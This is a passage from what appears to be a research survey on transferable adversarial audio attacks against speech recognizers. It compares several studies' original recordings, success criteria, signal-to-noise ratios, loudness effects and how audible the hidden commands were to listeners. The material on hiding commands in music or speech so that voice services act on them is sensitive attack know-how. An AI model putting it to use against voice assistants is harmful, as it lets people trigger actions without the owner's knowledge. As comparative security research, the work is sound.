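ZQ-Attack includes a similar term, based on MFCCs, but removing it made little difference. Only four of 160 combinations of command and recognizer failed without it. Because a combination counted as a success if even one recording worked, this test could easily miss a moderate effect.

### Loudness, and what the studies can be compared on

The studies differ so much in their set-ups that we can't rank the attacks by their headline rates.

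| Study | Original recording | What counts as success | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdullah and colleagues, DeepSpeech twins | Read speech | Exact target text | Not directly comparable, since PGD capped each sample |
| Chen and colleagues | Song | Command among the top five or ten transcripts | 4 to 12 dB |
| Olivier and colleagues | Read speech | Share of the target text | 30 or 22 dB |
| Guo and colleagues | Music | Service outputs the command | Not reported |
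| Fang and colleagues | Songs | Exact target text | 13 to 25 dB |
| Jin and colleagues | Read speech | More than half of the characters wrong | 8 to 15 dB |

No two of these studies match in all three respects. The original recording matters because music without words contains no sentence for the perturbation to override. Guo and colleagues observed that speech was generally harder to attack than music, although they state in their conclusion that dialogue gave a higher success rate than rock. The high success rates in the studies that used songs may therefore not apply to recorded speech.

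Louder perturbations often transfer better, as the runner-up transcripts did between DeepSpeech models, but transfer does not rise steadily with loudness. Guo and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise while attacking Kaldi with 20 recordings. As the noise increased, successes on the three services rose from 5 out of 60 to 27, fell to zero, climbed to 35 and fell again to 3. At the peak of 35, the noise completely covered the music. They argue that noise first makes a perturbation more robust and then destroys the context that speech recognition needs. With so few recordings, some of the swings may be due to chance. They also checked the services repeatedly during each attack and counted a success if any check succeeded, so the figures overstate how well a single finished recording transfers.

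The comparison by Olivier and colleagues at 30 and 22 decibels is cleaner. In it, the louder perturbation improved transfer only between models with self-supervised pretraining. Loudness seems to strengthen a response that the receiving model already shares with the source model. If the two models respond in unrelated ways, a louder perturbation mainly causes more errors.

Extra loudness also makes an attack's success less meaningful if people can hear the command. A loud enough recording of someone speaking the command would "transfer" to every good recognizer, but it would not be an adversarial example. Fang and colleagues asked 38 people to listen to their recordings. Through loudspeakers, listeners reported background speech in 15% of cases and recognized 4% of the commands after hearing the recording twice. Through headphones, they reported speech in 46% of cases and recognized 23% of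 the commands.
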